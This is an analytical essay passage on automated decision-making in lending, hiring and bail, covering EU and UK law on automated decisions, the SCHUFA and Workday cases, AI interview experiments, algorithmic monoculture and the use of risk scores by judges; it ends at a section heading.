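Under the ruling, whether a decision is automated depends on what settles the outcome, not who signs the letter, so an officer who turns down everyone below a cut-off does not make the decision human. The Court did not specify how much independence would be enough. A bank that follows the score in almost every case is covered, but a bank whose officers approve a third of low-scoring applicants might not be. The Court left the facts to the judges in Wiesbaden. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, they had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal of OQ's loan, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the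 GDPR's requirements.

Under the ruling, if the score is the decision, an applicant can exercise the right to human intervention only against the credit agency. Someone at SCHUFA can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but cannot lend anyone money. The ruling therefore seems more useful to an applicant for getting an explanation than for getting a human decision.

### What explanation the applicant can demand

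In February 2025 the Court considered explanations of automated decisions in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's summary, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company then failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. What it did tell her suggested that her credit was very good, although its assessment had led to the refusal.

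An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman should get the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores the company had calculated the same way over a year. The company thought trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

The Court took neither side. It held that a company must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that duty. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the van buyer's bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had owed €2,000 less.

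When a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

The Court's main reason for requiring an explanation was that people cannot usefully contest a decision they do not understand.

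### The law in December 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would have opened with a list of when automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would have settled the argument about "necessary" in the banks' favour.

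EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a separate paper, EDRi (2026) described Article 22 as one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards and warned that the new contract test would weaken it. EDRi's objection is a fair reading of the text. But a bank that relies on the contract exception must offer human intervention under either wording, so the proposal would have had more effect on when a model may decide than on what an applicant can do afterwards.

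The proposal has not become law, so for now the original Article 22 and the two rulings apply. An early draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU legislation, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its agreed position in October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training and cookies, and does not list Article 22 among the changes. Talks between the Council and the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has a position too. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest group was divided.

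When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept its own version of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further by replacing Article 22 in that version with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026, along with most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

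A British bank no longer needs a contract, a law or consent to let a model refuse a loan, unless the decision uses sensitive data. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, have a person intervene and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

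These duties apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful. British courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, which the CJEU decided after the UK had left the EU, so a British lender has more room to argue that an officer who looked at a score made the decision. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance on automated decisions in the spring, but in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming.

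In both the UK and the EU, a bank is often allowed to use a model to refuse the woman her loan, and she can then ask for a human to review the decision. In the EU, the bank must first justify using a model alone to make the decision.

### A human, or only an explanation?

Philosophers have given the applicant's claim to be given reasons a firmer basis than the GDPR's preamble does. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) derives this claim from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People live under institutions that have power over them and cannot realistically be avoided. To look after themselves, they need to be able to act on their interests and values and represent them to those in charge.

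Explanations help with this in two ways. They let a person plan. If the woman knows that the bank counts missed payments for three years, she can wait a year or pay off a card before she applies again. They also let her find mistakes in a past decision. If the bank has recorded a stranger's debt under her name, she has to learn that the debt counted against her before she can have it corrected.

According to Vredenburgh, a person needs to know which rule produced the result and why the institution has that rule, but not the full workings of the system. Vredenburgh argues that institutions can explain this much without an intolerable burden.

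The woman can try another bank, but if several banks buy scores from the same agency, the same error will affect her application at each one. The argument about institutions that people cannot avoid therefore applies more clearly to SCHUFA than to any one lender.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) had already argued that it is a double standard to demand more from a machine than the kind of explanation we accept from people. They think the demand rests on too flattering a picture of human reasoning. Human decisions are opaque too, because people have prejudices they are unaware of and sincerely give explanations that are not the real causes of what they did. We don't ask a loan officer what happened in her brain when she refused a loan, but accept an explanation in terms of her beliefs and aims, such as "I thought your income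 was too irregular".

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban models because their inner workings are hard to follow. It is a much weaker reply to Vredenburgh, whose argument applies to the officer as well. If the officer's stated reasons are not the real ones, the woman may pay off a card for nothing. If the officer and the model were equally opaque, that would be a reason to demand better explanations from both.

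A model even has an advantage over an officer here, because the bank can change one entry in the woman's file, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. It cannot do this reliably with an officer, who remembers the first file and may want to appear consistent. But this does not help her if the company's explanation does not match the assessment it used, as the Austrian case shows.

Vredenburgh's demand for the reason behind a rule is harder to meet with a model. Suppose the model lowers the scores of people who apply late at night because such applicants have defaulted more often. The bank can tell a woman who applied at midnight that this is the rule and that it predicts defaults. She may still ask why the hour should count against her, when she applied then because she works all day. The people who answer for the bank's rules have to decide whether predicting defaults is reason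 enough, but they can decide this once for all applicants instead of judging each case.

If the officer and the model reach the same outcome and give the woman equally true and useful explanations, she can plan and correct errors equally well in either case. The claim to reasons therefore does not favor the officer. Vredenburgh's argument supports a right to an explanation from any source, and a ban on models would not secure that right, because officers can be vague too.

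### Who should hear her objection

Contesting a decision may seem to need a human more than explaining it does, but a language model may be able to handle some appeals too. The woman might have missed her payment because she was in hospital, which the model has no field for. An officer can listen to this and make an exception. A language model can also read her letter and ask for a discharge note, and it might apply the same standard to everyone who writes in. Huq points out that human reviewers also overturn correct decisions.

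She needs a reviewer that can consider new facts and has the power to change the result. If the law requires a human reviewer, the best reason is probably that a person can be held responsible for the decision. That reason is weaker for a bank than for a court, because the bank is itself liable for what it does.

Adams-Prassl rejects the right to a human decision and would instead involve people before and after the automated decision. At a bank, staff could choose which facts the model may use, deal with complaints, and regularly check which applicants it refuses.

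By the standard of that proposal, Article 22 focuses on the wrong moment, because its ban depends on whether a human took part in the individual decision. A bank can arrange that by having an officer confirm the model's recommendation. The decision is then formally human, and the applicant may lose the right she would have had to contest it if the model had decided alone. SCHUFA limits this tactic, but banks still have an incentive to use it. The critique does not show that human involvement is worthless, since Adams-Prassl's proposal would keep Article 22's provision for staff to hear complaints.

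### What happens when models lend

Evidence about results is better for loans than for many other decisions, because lenders can see who repays. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports the most direct comparison, a randomised experiment at an American car lender in which human underwriters handled some loans and an automated system handled others. The automated loans earned roughly 10 percent more profit and had a default rate roughly 7 percent lower, and the gap was larger for riskier and more complicated loans. This is strong evidence that the system judged risk better, but weaker evidence that borrowers gained, because a lender can also make more profit by charging them more.

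Human lenders can be biased for ordinary reasons, such as how their employer evaluates them. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British high-cost lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. The examiners were biased against immigrants and older people when judged by the firm's long-run profits, but not when judged by the short-run measure the firm used to evaluate them. They seem to have followed that measure, and a model trained on it could have learned the same bias.

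Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that automation helped some people whom banks had served badly. Their *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* examines the loans that the American government guaranteed for small businesses during the pandemic. Black-owned businesses got theirs mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses. But the lenders carried no credit risk, so the study covers how they handled applications, not how well they predicted repayment.

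Better prediction does not help everyone equally. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared older statistical models with machine learning on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and the gap in interest rates grew. The study did not compare models with loan officers, so it is no evidence that those borrowers would do better with an officer.

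All such research is limited because lenders learn only whether the people they approved repaid, not whether those they refused would have. The number of wrongful refusals, which matters most to applicants, is therefore the hardest to measure.

### Ninety-five more loans

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. An officer would approve 600, of whom 30 would default. A model would approve 700, of whom 35 would default. The default rate is 5 percent in both cases, but with the model 95 more people would get a loan and repay it (665 rather than 570).

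On the outcome account, those 95 people are a strong reason to use the model, since the bank's loans are no riskier on average. Five more people default, which can ruin their credit for years. But a default would have to be more than 19 times as bad as a repaid loan is good for the harm to those five to outweigh the benefit to the 95.

Under a strict anthropocentric view, the officer would decide and the 95 would go without loans. Few people defend that for banks, and Engin and colleagues' absolute limit is meant for governments. Someone with a moderate view has to decide how much a human decision is worth, and it may help to consider an applicant who does not know how either the officer or the model would judge her. Her chance of getting a loan that she repays is 57 percent if the officer decides and 66.5 percent if the model does. To choose the officer, she would have to value a human decision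 enough to give up 9.5 percentage points. Some applicants might, and the bank could offer them an officer, but it is difficult to see why they should be able to impose that choice on the rest.

The 95 is also a net figure, so some people may lose out. Suppose the officer and the model would both approve 450 applicants, of whom 20 would default. The officer would also approve 150 whom the model would reject, of whom 10 would default, and the model would approve 250 whom the officer would reject, of whom 15 would default. Switching to the model then gives loans to 235 more people who will repay them and denies loans to 140 who would also have repaid. If most of the 140 are recent immigrants with short credit records, the switch may be unfair even though the total improves.

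The best argument for human review is that it can help applicants whom the model refuses but a loan officer would approve. If everyone the model refuses asks for a review, and the officer judges them as well as before, the bank approves every applicant whom either the model or the officer would have approved.

| Who decides | Approved | Default | Repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 600 | 30 | 570 |
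| Model | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Model, with the officer reviewing every refusal | 850 | 45 | 805 |

The default rate rises only slightly, to 5.3 percent. Real gains would be smaller, because many people never contest a refusal and an officer who has seen the model's answer may agree with it. But review after the decision can still recover some of the 140 while keeping the 235, all of which would be lost if the officer had to decide every case.

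## Jobs: automated interviews and screening

A machine can take over one stage of hiring while people keep the others. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this on the job interview, in an experiment with about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms.

### When a machine asks the questions

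The researchers randomly assigned applicants who had passed a first screening to one of three groups. A human recruiter interviewed the first group. A voice agent, a program that uses a language model to hold a spoken conversation, interviewed the second and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Applicants in the third group could choose between the two. The recruiters and the agent followed the same interview guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. All applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

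Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this. The recruiters reviewed each interview and the applicant's test scores before deciding. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports 67,056 randomised applications. The main comparison uses the 53,660 that went directly to a human or an AI interviewer.

Among applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73 percent received a job offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12 percent. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to start one and stay at least a month. PSG's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Among applicants who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6 percent more likely to be employed after a month, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to people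 who were unsuited to the work. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Jabarian and Henkel's explanation is that the AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. The recruiters' own role may also have mattered. They listened to the AI's interviews afterwards, but the only human interviews they reviewed were their own. The experiment therefore changed both who asked the questions and whether the person judging the answers had taken part in the conversation. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to people they had not interviewed, and some of that difference could come from not having taken part.

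Humans made the hiring decisions in all three groups, so the experiment does not measure how well a system would choose whom to hire. It provides more evidence about how applicants experience the interview. They rated the two kinds of interview about equally, although they found the AI less natural. The share who reported gender discrimination was 3.30 percent with the AI and 5.98 percent with a human. About 5 percent of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. In the group that could choose, 78 percent chose the AI, but they were choosing only who would ask the questions, and a person would still listen to their answers.

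### Mobley v. Workday

Screening comes before interviews, and an applicant whom software screens out may never reach a person. Derek Mobley says software has screened him out more than 100 times. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has suffered from anxiety and depression. He applied to companies that use Workday's software to collect and process job applications, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One of these tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

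The central claim is one of disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Judge Rita Lin has made several rulings, none of which decides whether the tools discriminate:

- In July 2024 she held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use it, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports.
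- In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Her reason, in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), was that the plaintiffs had alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people.
- In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, according to HR Dive (2026).
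- In June she kept the claims under California law, and in July she refused Workday permission for an early appeal. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists both rulings.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that collective and to refuse class actions for the other claims, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but so far it is only Workday's argument. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

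Workday's main defence is that people make the decisions, and it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". In earlier rulings, Lin did not accept that this defence was sufficient. She wrote that even if the software cannot reject anyone without some action by the employer, the claim is that it takes part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores.

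The case would not require a human to do the screening. Older applicants could bring the same kind of claim if recruiters reading résumés rejected them at the same rate. The case also weakens the argument that nobody is accountable for an automated rejection, because a court may hold the vendor liable. But Mobley has been in court for more than three years, and in June Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests.

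Researchers have had better access to pymetrics, a vendor that Mobley's complaint also mentions. Applicants play online games, and a model uses their play to decide whether to recommend them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. American regulators treat a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Pymetrics passed this test easily across all jobs combined, since its models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. But when the researchers checked each position separately, about one in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. This happened even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every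 model it builds.

### A dismissal that managers could not stop

In his essay *The Machine Fired Me* (2018), Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, described losing his job to an automated process. He was eight months into a three-year contract when his key card stopped working. Over the following days, the company's systems closed his accounts one after another. His manager and a director wanted him to stay, but neither could stop the process, and security guards who had received an automatic email escorted him out of the building.

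Diallo's contract lapsed because an earlier manager, whom the company had laid off, had not renewed it in a new computer system. The system then sent out the orders that follow a dismissal, each triggering the next. It took three weeks to reinstate Diallo, and the company did not pay him for that time.

No part of the process that dismissed Diallo evaluated him, so the error was not a model's misjudgment. A clerk working through a list of expired contracts might have phoned Diallo's manager and fixed the mistake in five minutes. That is a good argument for letting someone override a dismissal before it takes effect. It is a weaker argument for having a human start every dismissal, since a human started this one by forgetting a form. As in Catherine Taylor's case, the argument for the override is that it would produce better results.

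### What applicants say they want

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to compare imaginary hiring systems. Each participant saw eight pairs and chose which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems differed at random in who decides, how many qualified applicants they wrongly reject, and what safeguards they offer. The table gives the average effect of each change on the chance that participants chose a system.

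| Change to the system | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | +28.5 |
| A human decides after AI suggestions or screening, instead of AI alone | +27.2 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | +15.6 |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

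This comes close to a same-outcome comparison, because participants preferred a human even when the stated error rate was the same. It also suggests a possible value for R, the weight people give to a human decision. Having a human decide affected choices about as much as 200 fewer wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants, far more than the 20 in the earlier loan example. But Wang and colleagues caution that such effects don't measure how much of one thing people would give up for another. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants didn't risk losing a job by favouring the less accurate system.

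The study also tested why people value safeguards. Applicants valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 300 of every 1,000 qualified people as when it rejected 100. If they wanted an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it much more at the higher error rate. The result fits the idea that people care about having an appeal for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust an appeal less when the company offering it makes more mistakes, which could also explain the result.

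Participants liked "AI suggests, human decides" only 3 points better than "AI screens applicants first, human decides", even though under the second arrangement the AI rejects some applicants without any person reading their applications. This small gap is hard to explain if people prefer humans because they want human attention. Many participants may have reacted to the word "human" without working out whether a human would see their application.

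Other surveys are consistent with the main result. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions, and a later one in which American workers were more worried than hopeful about AI at work. They also cite a study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

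This seems to conflict with the 78 percent in the Philippines who chose the AI. The two groups live in different countries, and one was making a real choice while the other was imagining one. But the simplest explanation is probably that they answered different questions, since a person can be happy to talk to a machine and still want a human to decide.

### A preference or a right?

If most applicants want a human to decide, that is a reason to offer them one, but not enough reason by itself to forbid the automated alternative. At PSG, nearly four in five of the applicants who had a choice chose the automated interviewer, and a law requiring human interviewers would have overruled them. An opt-out would have given the rest a human interviewer without taking anything from the others.

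Even an opt-out from automated interviews needs a stronger justification than an applicant's preference for a human. She might also prefer an interviewer of her own age, and few people think the employer owes her one. Her wish for a human counts for more if it protects something important, such as her chance to explain an odd career history. But that argument depends on humans listening better, and the interview experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do.

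Giving applicants a choice has practical difficulties as well. Someone who badly needs work may not dare to ask for special treatment. Employers could also come to treat choosing the AI as a bad sign, since the applicants in the Philippines who chose it had lower test scores on average than those who chose a recruiter. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the rules do not require employers to provide one.

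A strict defender of human decisions would not rely on surveys anyway, because whether a machine's decision wrongs an applicant does not depend on whether she minds it. The surveys do support giving applicants the option of a human decision, at least where this does not make other people worse off.

### The same answer from every employer

The outcome account gives a separate reason to restrict automated hiring when many employers use the same system, regardless of whether applicants like machines.

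Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each has a 50 percent chance of rejecting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. If all ten use one system that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 50 percent. Each employer looks as accurate as before, and the average applicant still gets five rejections. But out of 1,000 such applicants, about 500 are now rejected by all ten employers, instead of about one.

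| How the ten employers decide | Each rejects her | All ten reject her |
|---|---|---|
| Independent recruiters | 50% | 0.1% |
| Independent models | 50% | 0.1% |
| Independent but less accurate recruiters or models | 60% | 0.6% |
| One shared model | 50% | 50% |
| One shared, more accurate model | 30% | 30% |

The last row matters most for the outcome account. Any single employer that replaces its recruiters with the better model makes 200 fewer wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants, but when all ten employers do so, they all reject the same 300 people. A person needs only one job, so her first acceptance is worth far more to her than her tenth. An outcome account based on people's real options therefore has to include the combined effect of all the decisions they face.

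In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman turn this into an argument about fairness. They argue that an employer that rejects people for an arbitrary reason, such as a quirk in its data, does not usually wrong them, because other employers have other quirks. But when one algorithm, or several trained on the same data, applies the same quirk across a field, it shuts some people out of many opportunities for no good reason. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) stresses that on Creel and Hellman's view this is unfair even if the system is accurate overall. Their argument covers only arbitrary exclusion, so it does not apply to a would-be pilot whom every airline rejects for poor eyesight.

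Shared algorithms can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), model firms that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one that all the firms share. With a shared ranking, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistakes, while a fresh evaluation might catch them. The firms can therefore end up with weaker staff overall, even though the shared ranking is more accurate than any one firm's own. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a different model in which a shared system makes applicants better off on average, though not those whom every firm rejects. The gain plausibly arises because applicants whom every firm accepts can take the job they like best.

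### How often it happens

Bommasani and colleagues' data from pymetrics offer the first large measurement in real hiring. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any. The models rejected about 42 percent of applications on average. If each position had independently rejected that share, about 0.02 percent of these applicants would have been rejected for all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues' more careful baseline was also well below the observed rate.

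Four percent is still far below the 50 percent in the example. Pymetrics used 555 models, generally trained on a client's current employees in the role, and only 42 served more than one company. The models mainly had in common the applicant's results from the same set of games, and pymetrics kept and reused those results for 330 days. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

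Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. They suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may come from having a single vendor. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The simulation partly addresses this problem, since at least 52 of 495 models would have recommended each applicant, so none was unsuitable for everything. But the study did not test whether the games predict good work, so its results don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

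A long run of rejections does not prove that a shared system caused them. If 100 employers each independently reject 97 percent of applicants, about 5 percent of people who apply to all 100 will be rejected every time. Mobley's rejections could be the result of a biased tool or a crowded labour market, and his record alone is not enough to tell which.

### Variety without a human

Bringing back human recruiters is one way to make decisions more varied. If the only alternative is a single shared model, recruiters may be the better choice under the outcome account, even if they make more mistakes. In the table, ten recruiters who each wrongly reject 60 percent of qualified applicants shut out far fewer people than one model that wrongly rejects 30 percent. But ten separate models with the same error rate as the recruiters would shut out just as few.

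Human decisions don't reliably vary, either. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) observes that hiring managers who share social biases will mistakenly reject the same kinds of people. Recruiters who all see the same vendor's score may also make the same decision, so a law that only required a person to sign each rejection would change little.

Even a little variety in how employers screen applicants makes a large difference. If nine employers share the model and the tenth decides independently, the applicant's chance of rejection everywhere falls from 50 to 25 percent, and a second independent employer lowers it to 12.5 percent. Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to the algorithms. An employer could, for example, interview a few people chosen at random from just below the cut-off. Few employers have much reason to do this alone, because they would give up better predictions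 while the benefit went mostly to applicants. Protecting variety will probably require a regulator that monitors how many employers depend on each vendor.

It can be hard to tell from outside how uniform a vendor's product is. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but the company says that each customer switches on and configures the AI features. It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data. To sue together, the plaintiffs need to show that these features work as one system. The variety Workday claims would make an applicant less likely to be rejected everywhere.

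## Bail and parole: risk scores and the judges who overrule them

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the accused can wait for trial at home. The judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, require a deposit called cash bail, or order detention. Parole boards make a similar decision years later, when a prisoner asks to serve the rest of a sentence outside prison under supervision. Both judges and parole boards have to estimate what a person will do if released, and in much of the United States they now see a risk score first. A wrong estimate may send a defendant to jail, and defendants can't turn to another judge the way rejected job applicants can try another employer.

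### What a risk score predicts

A risk score reflects how often people with similar records missed a court date, were arrested again, or were arrested for violence after release. A tool may score each of these outcomes separately. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violence. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into a recommendation, so the same defendant can get different recommendations in two counties.

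The score estimates what will happen if the judge simply releases someone. It does not estimate what cash bail would change. Imai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defendant:

| Kind of defendant | If released | If the judge requires cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest |
| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest |

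"Preventable" defendants would offend only if released, while "hopeless" defendants would offend either way. The two groups are equally risky if released, but bail prevents offenses only in the first. A "backlash" defendant is safe if released, and the score rates him as safe, but he may offend if bail keeps him in jail for a few weeks and he loses his job. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for each defendant's outcomes both with release and with bail, though they have not built one. Judges who decide without a score have the same problem, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

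### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the leading American ruling on risk scores. It concerns sentencing, but the trial judge had to decide, much as in a bail case, whether Loomis could safely live outside prison. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The commercial program COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk score. The sentence was six years of confinement and five of supervision.

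Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, for three reasons. The company that made COMPAS kept secret how the tool weighted each factor, so he could not check the score's accuracy. The score relied on data about groups, so his sentence was not individualized. The score also took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three complaints. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, including his number of arrests (12), and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. The court also accepted the use of sex, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misjudge both. It gave more weight to the complaint about groups, accepting that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department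 had warned that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

The court ruled that judges may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must include written warnings, including that the method is secret, that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said he would have imposed it without the score.

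This rule is hard to apply consistently. If other factors must already be enough to support the sentence, the score can never change the outcome, and judges have little reason to read it. But if the score may decide a close case, it determines the sentence in that case. The court does allow judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set the terms of supervision, and a score is useful for those purposes only if it sometimes changes a judge's decision.

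A recommendation can also change decisions without improving anyone's judgement. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, apparently because they changed how much blame the judge risked. A judge who releases someone against advice will look worse if that person commits a crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models this effect by treating the recommendation as a default that a judge is reluctant to depart from. A judge can therefore give independent reasons, as *Loomis* requires, and still have followed the recommendation to avoid blame.

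Huq reads *Loomis* as ruling out fully automated bail decisions. But much of the court's reasoning concerned flaws that engineers could fix, and the court said its warnings should change with the evidence. Only its objection to relying on group data would apply to a perfectly tested system.

### New York's judges and a prediction model

The main argument for giving scores more influence is that judges predict badly. The best-known evidence is now dated. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 and compared its choices with the judges'.

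As with refused borrowers, nobody knows what detained defendants would have done, so there is no outcome to check when the model would release someone the judge jailed. The researchers got around this by relying on New York's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The model can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, which leaves 80 released, all with known outcomes. If fewer of them fail than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge did, and the comparison uses only defendants who were actually released.

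This method can only estimate the effects of making a lenient judge stricter. To estimate what would happen if the model ranked everyone, the researchers had to use similar defendants whom judges released to infer how detained defendants would have behaved. In that simulation, the model could cut crime, which here includes failing to return to court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. It could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

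These are simulated results, and the larger figures depend on detained people resembling released ones in ways the data don't record. Ashesh Rambachan's later work on New York judges is more cautious. He estimates that at least 20 percent of them make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a minimum, it is consistent with the larger problem the 2018 study suggests but does not confirm it.

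In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, untrained people predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, but in three other datasets the algorithms were more accurate than people. The algorithms' advantage was especially large when participants were not told after each prediction whether they had been right. Bail judges also lack immediate feedback, since they may wait months to learn how a release turned out and never learn what a detained defendant would have done.

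### What happens when judges overrule the score

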